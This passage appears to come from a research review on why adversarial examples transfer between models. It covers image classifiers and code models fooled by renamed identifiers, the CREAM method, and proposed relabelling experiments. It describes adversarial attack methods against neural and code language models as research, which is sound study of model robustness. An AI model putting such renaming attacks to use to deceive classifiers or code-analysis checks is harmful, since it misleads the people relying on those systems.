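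Waseda and colleagues found that models made the same mistakes more often when the attack targeted two models at once. When they altered 5,000 images using only a ResNet-18, 4,586 fooled it, and 676 of those also fooled a different network, VGG-16. Both networks gave the same wrong answer on 63% of the 676. When the attack also used a DenseNet-121, only 3,012 images fooled the ResNet-18, but 1,058 of those fooled the VGG-16, and the two networks gave the same wrong answer on 80% of them.

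Experiments on code could also record whether both models choose the same wrong answer. In the function-naming test on GPT-4, the list of names in each prompt usually lacked the wrong name the small model had chosen. Adding that name to every list would show whether GPT-4 picks it more often than the other wrong names. Frequent matches would be good evidence of a shared feature, but rare matches would be weaker evidence against one, since models can use the same features with different weights.

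### Robust models as surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that adversarially trained image classifiers, which are trained on images altered to fool them, make better surrogates than standard ones. This contradicts a simple version of the hypothesis, which implies that a model trained to ignore non-robust features should make a poor surrogate because its adversarial examples can't exploit the features that other models use. The table gives the target models' accuracy on 2,000 adversarial photographs per surrogate, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

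| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Switching to an adversarially trained surrogate lowered accuracy by about 35 points on adversarially trained targets and 6 points on standard ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives models similar robust features, and therefore a shared weakness. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already found that attacks from robust classifiers transferred better, especially when they aimed at a chosen wrong answer, and attributed this to robust features being more universal.

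The finding is compatible with shared features if robustness is a matter of degree. A feature that is robust to small changes to an image may not be robust to larger ones, and Awad and colleagues allowed large changes, up to 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. An attack on a standard surrogate can exploit many fragile features and quirks, some of them specific to that model. An adversarially trained surrogate has fewer, so the attack has to change broader patterns that most models use.

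The little evidence from code suggests the opposite. In code search, names chosen using Wang and colleagues' adversarially finetuned CodeT5+ gained less on Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3 than names chosen using the original model, though the two results may have used different pairs of queries and programs. That finetuning used a fixed set of attacked programs, while adversarial training keeps searching for new ones as the model learns, so the results on code and images may not be comparable.

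### Counterfactual tests of names

A counterfactual test changes the names in a program, keeps everything else, and compares the model's answers. Shen and colleagues did this by giving functions the names of other functions. Gao and colleagues also tried to separate two ways in which names affect an answer. In their example, a model correctly named a function `sort`, but answered `open` after they renamed the variable `arr` to `f`. They suggest that `f` often stands for a file in functions called `open`. If so, the model had learned a real pattern in the data that was irrelevant to this function, as the hypothesis describes.

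Their method, CREAM, gets three scores for each possible answer from the same model: *Z_k* from the whole program, *Z_f* from the program without its identifiers, and *Z_t* from the identifiers alone. In training, the prediction is the average

(*Z_f* + *Z_k* + *Z_t*) / 3

and extra losses train the model to answer from the code alone and from the names alone. At test time, CREAM subtracts the part of the prediction that the names produce on their own. With equal weights, *Z_t* cancels out and the other two scores decide the answer. Names still count through *Z_k*, but only in combination with the code.

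Gao and colleagues tested CREAM on ordinary programs and on programs in which they had replaced each identifier with a random one from the dataset. The table shows how much CREAM improved CodeBERT.

| Task | Random identifiers | Ordinary programs |
|---|---|---|
| Function naming | +37.9% | +0.5% |
| Defect detection | +8.3% | +0.9% |
| Code classification | +1.9% | +0.3% |

The shortcut from names directly to answers did the most harm in function naming, where the answer is itself a name. Removing this shortcut did not reduce performance on ordinary programs, but replacing all names with placeholders did. Names are therefore useful evidence when a model reads them together with the code, while the shortcut seems to add little. The test used random names on one model at a time, so it does not show whether two models learn the same shortcuts.

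*When Names Disappear* compares tasks for a similar purpose. Removing meaningful names should hurt summaries, which describe a programmer's intent, but have little effect on tasks about what the code does when it runs. Performance fell on both, and the paper concludes that language models exploit statistical links between names and functionality. Distribution shift may also explain some of the drop, since code with obfuscated names looks unusual.

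### Relabelling adversarial programs

The experiment with relabelled photographs could be repeated with programs. Code classification would suit it, because models do well at it and random guessing among the 250 problems would be right only 0.4% of the time. The experimenter would fine-tune one model, choose a random wrong problem for each training program, and search for renamings that make the model predict that problem. A second model would then learn only from the renamed programs and their wrong labels. If it classified ordinary programs correctly well above 0.4% of the time, the renamings must have contained features that are useful in general.

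Attacks can nearly always steer an image classifier to a chosen class, but renaming identifiers often fails to steer a code model, and it probably succeeds more often when the target problem resembles the one the program solves. If only the successful attacks are kept, the wrong labels would be related to what the programs do, and a model could learn from that relation without using the names. Wallace's objection suggests training a control model on the same programs with the same wrong labels but their original names. Only accuracy above the control's would count as evidence that a model learned from the renaming.

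Two further versions of the experiment would help to separate the explanations. In one, the experimenter would choose names by simple word association, for example by picking the words most typical of the wrong problem in the training data. If a model learned as much from these programs, the useful features would be ordinary words that people recognize. In the other, the experimenter would use Nakkiran's method to search for names that fool one model but none of several retrained copies. If the hypothesis is right, a new model would learn almost nothing from programs with those names.

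Crawford and colleagues' work suggests a check that takes less compute because it needs no retraining. They applied small random changes, such as flips and crops, to adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while those built not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time. For code, the experimenter could rename a second, unrelated variable at random and see whether the adversarial program still fools the surrogate. If the renaming often changes the result, the search probably found a quirk of that model.

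To connect relabelling with transfer, the experimenter would train CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on the relabelled programs made with one surrogate, and measure how often that surrogate's adversarial programs fool a normally trained version of each model. If shared features cause the transfer, the models that learn most from the relabelled programs should also be the easiest to fool, as they were in the experiment with five image networks. Four models are too few to establish a trend, so the experimenter should repeat the test with several surrogates and random starts.
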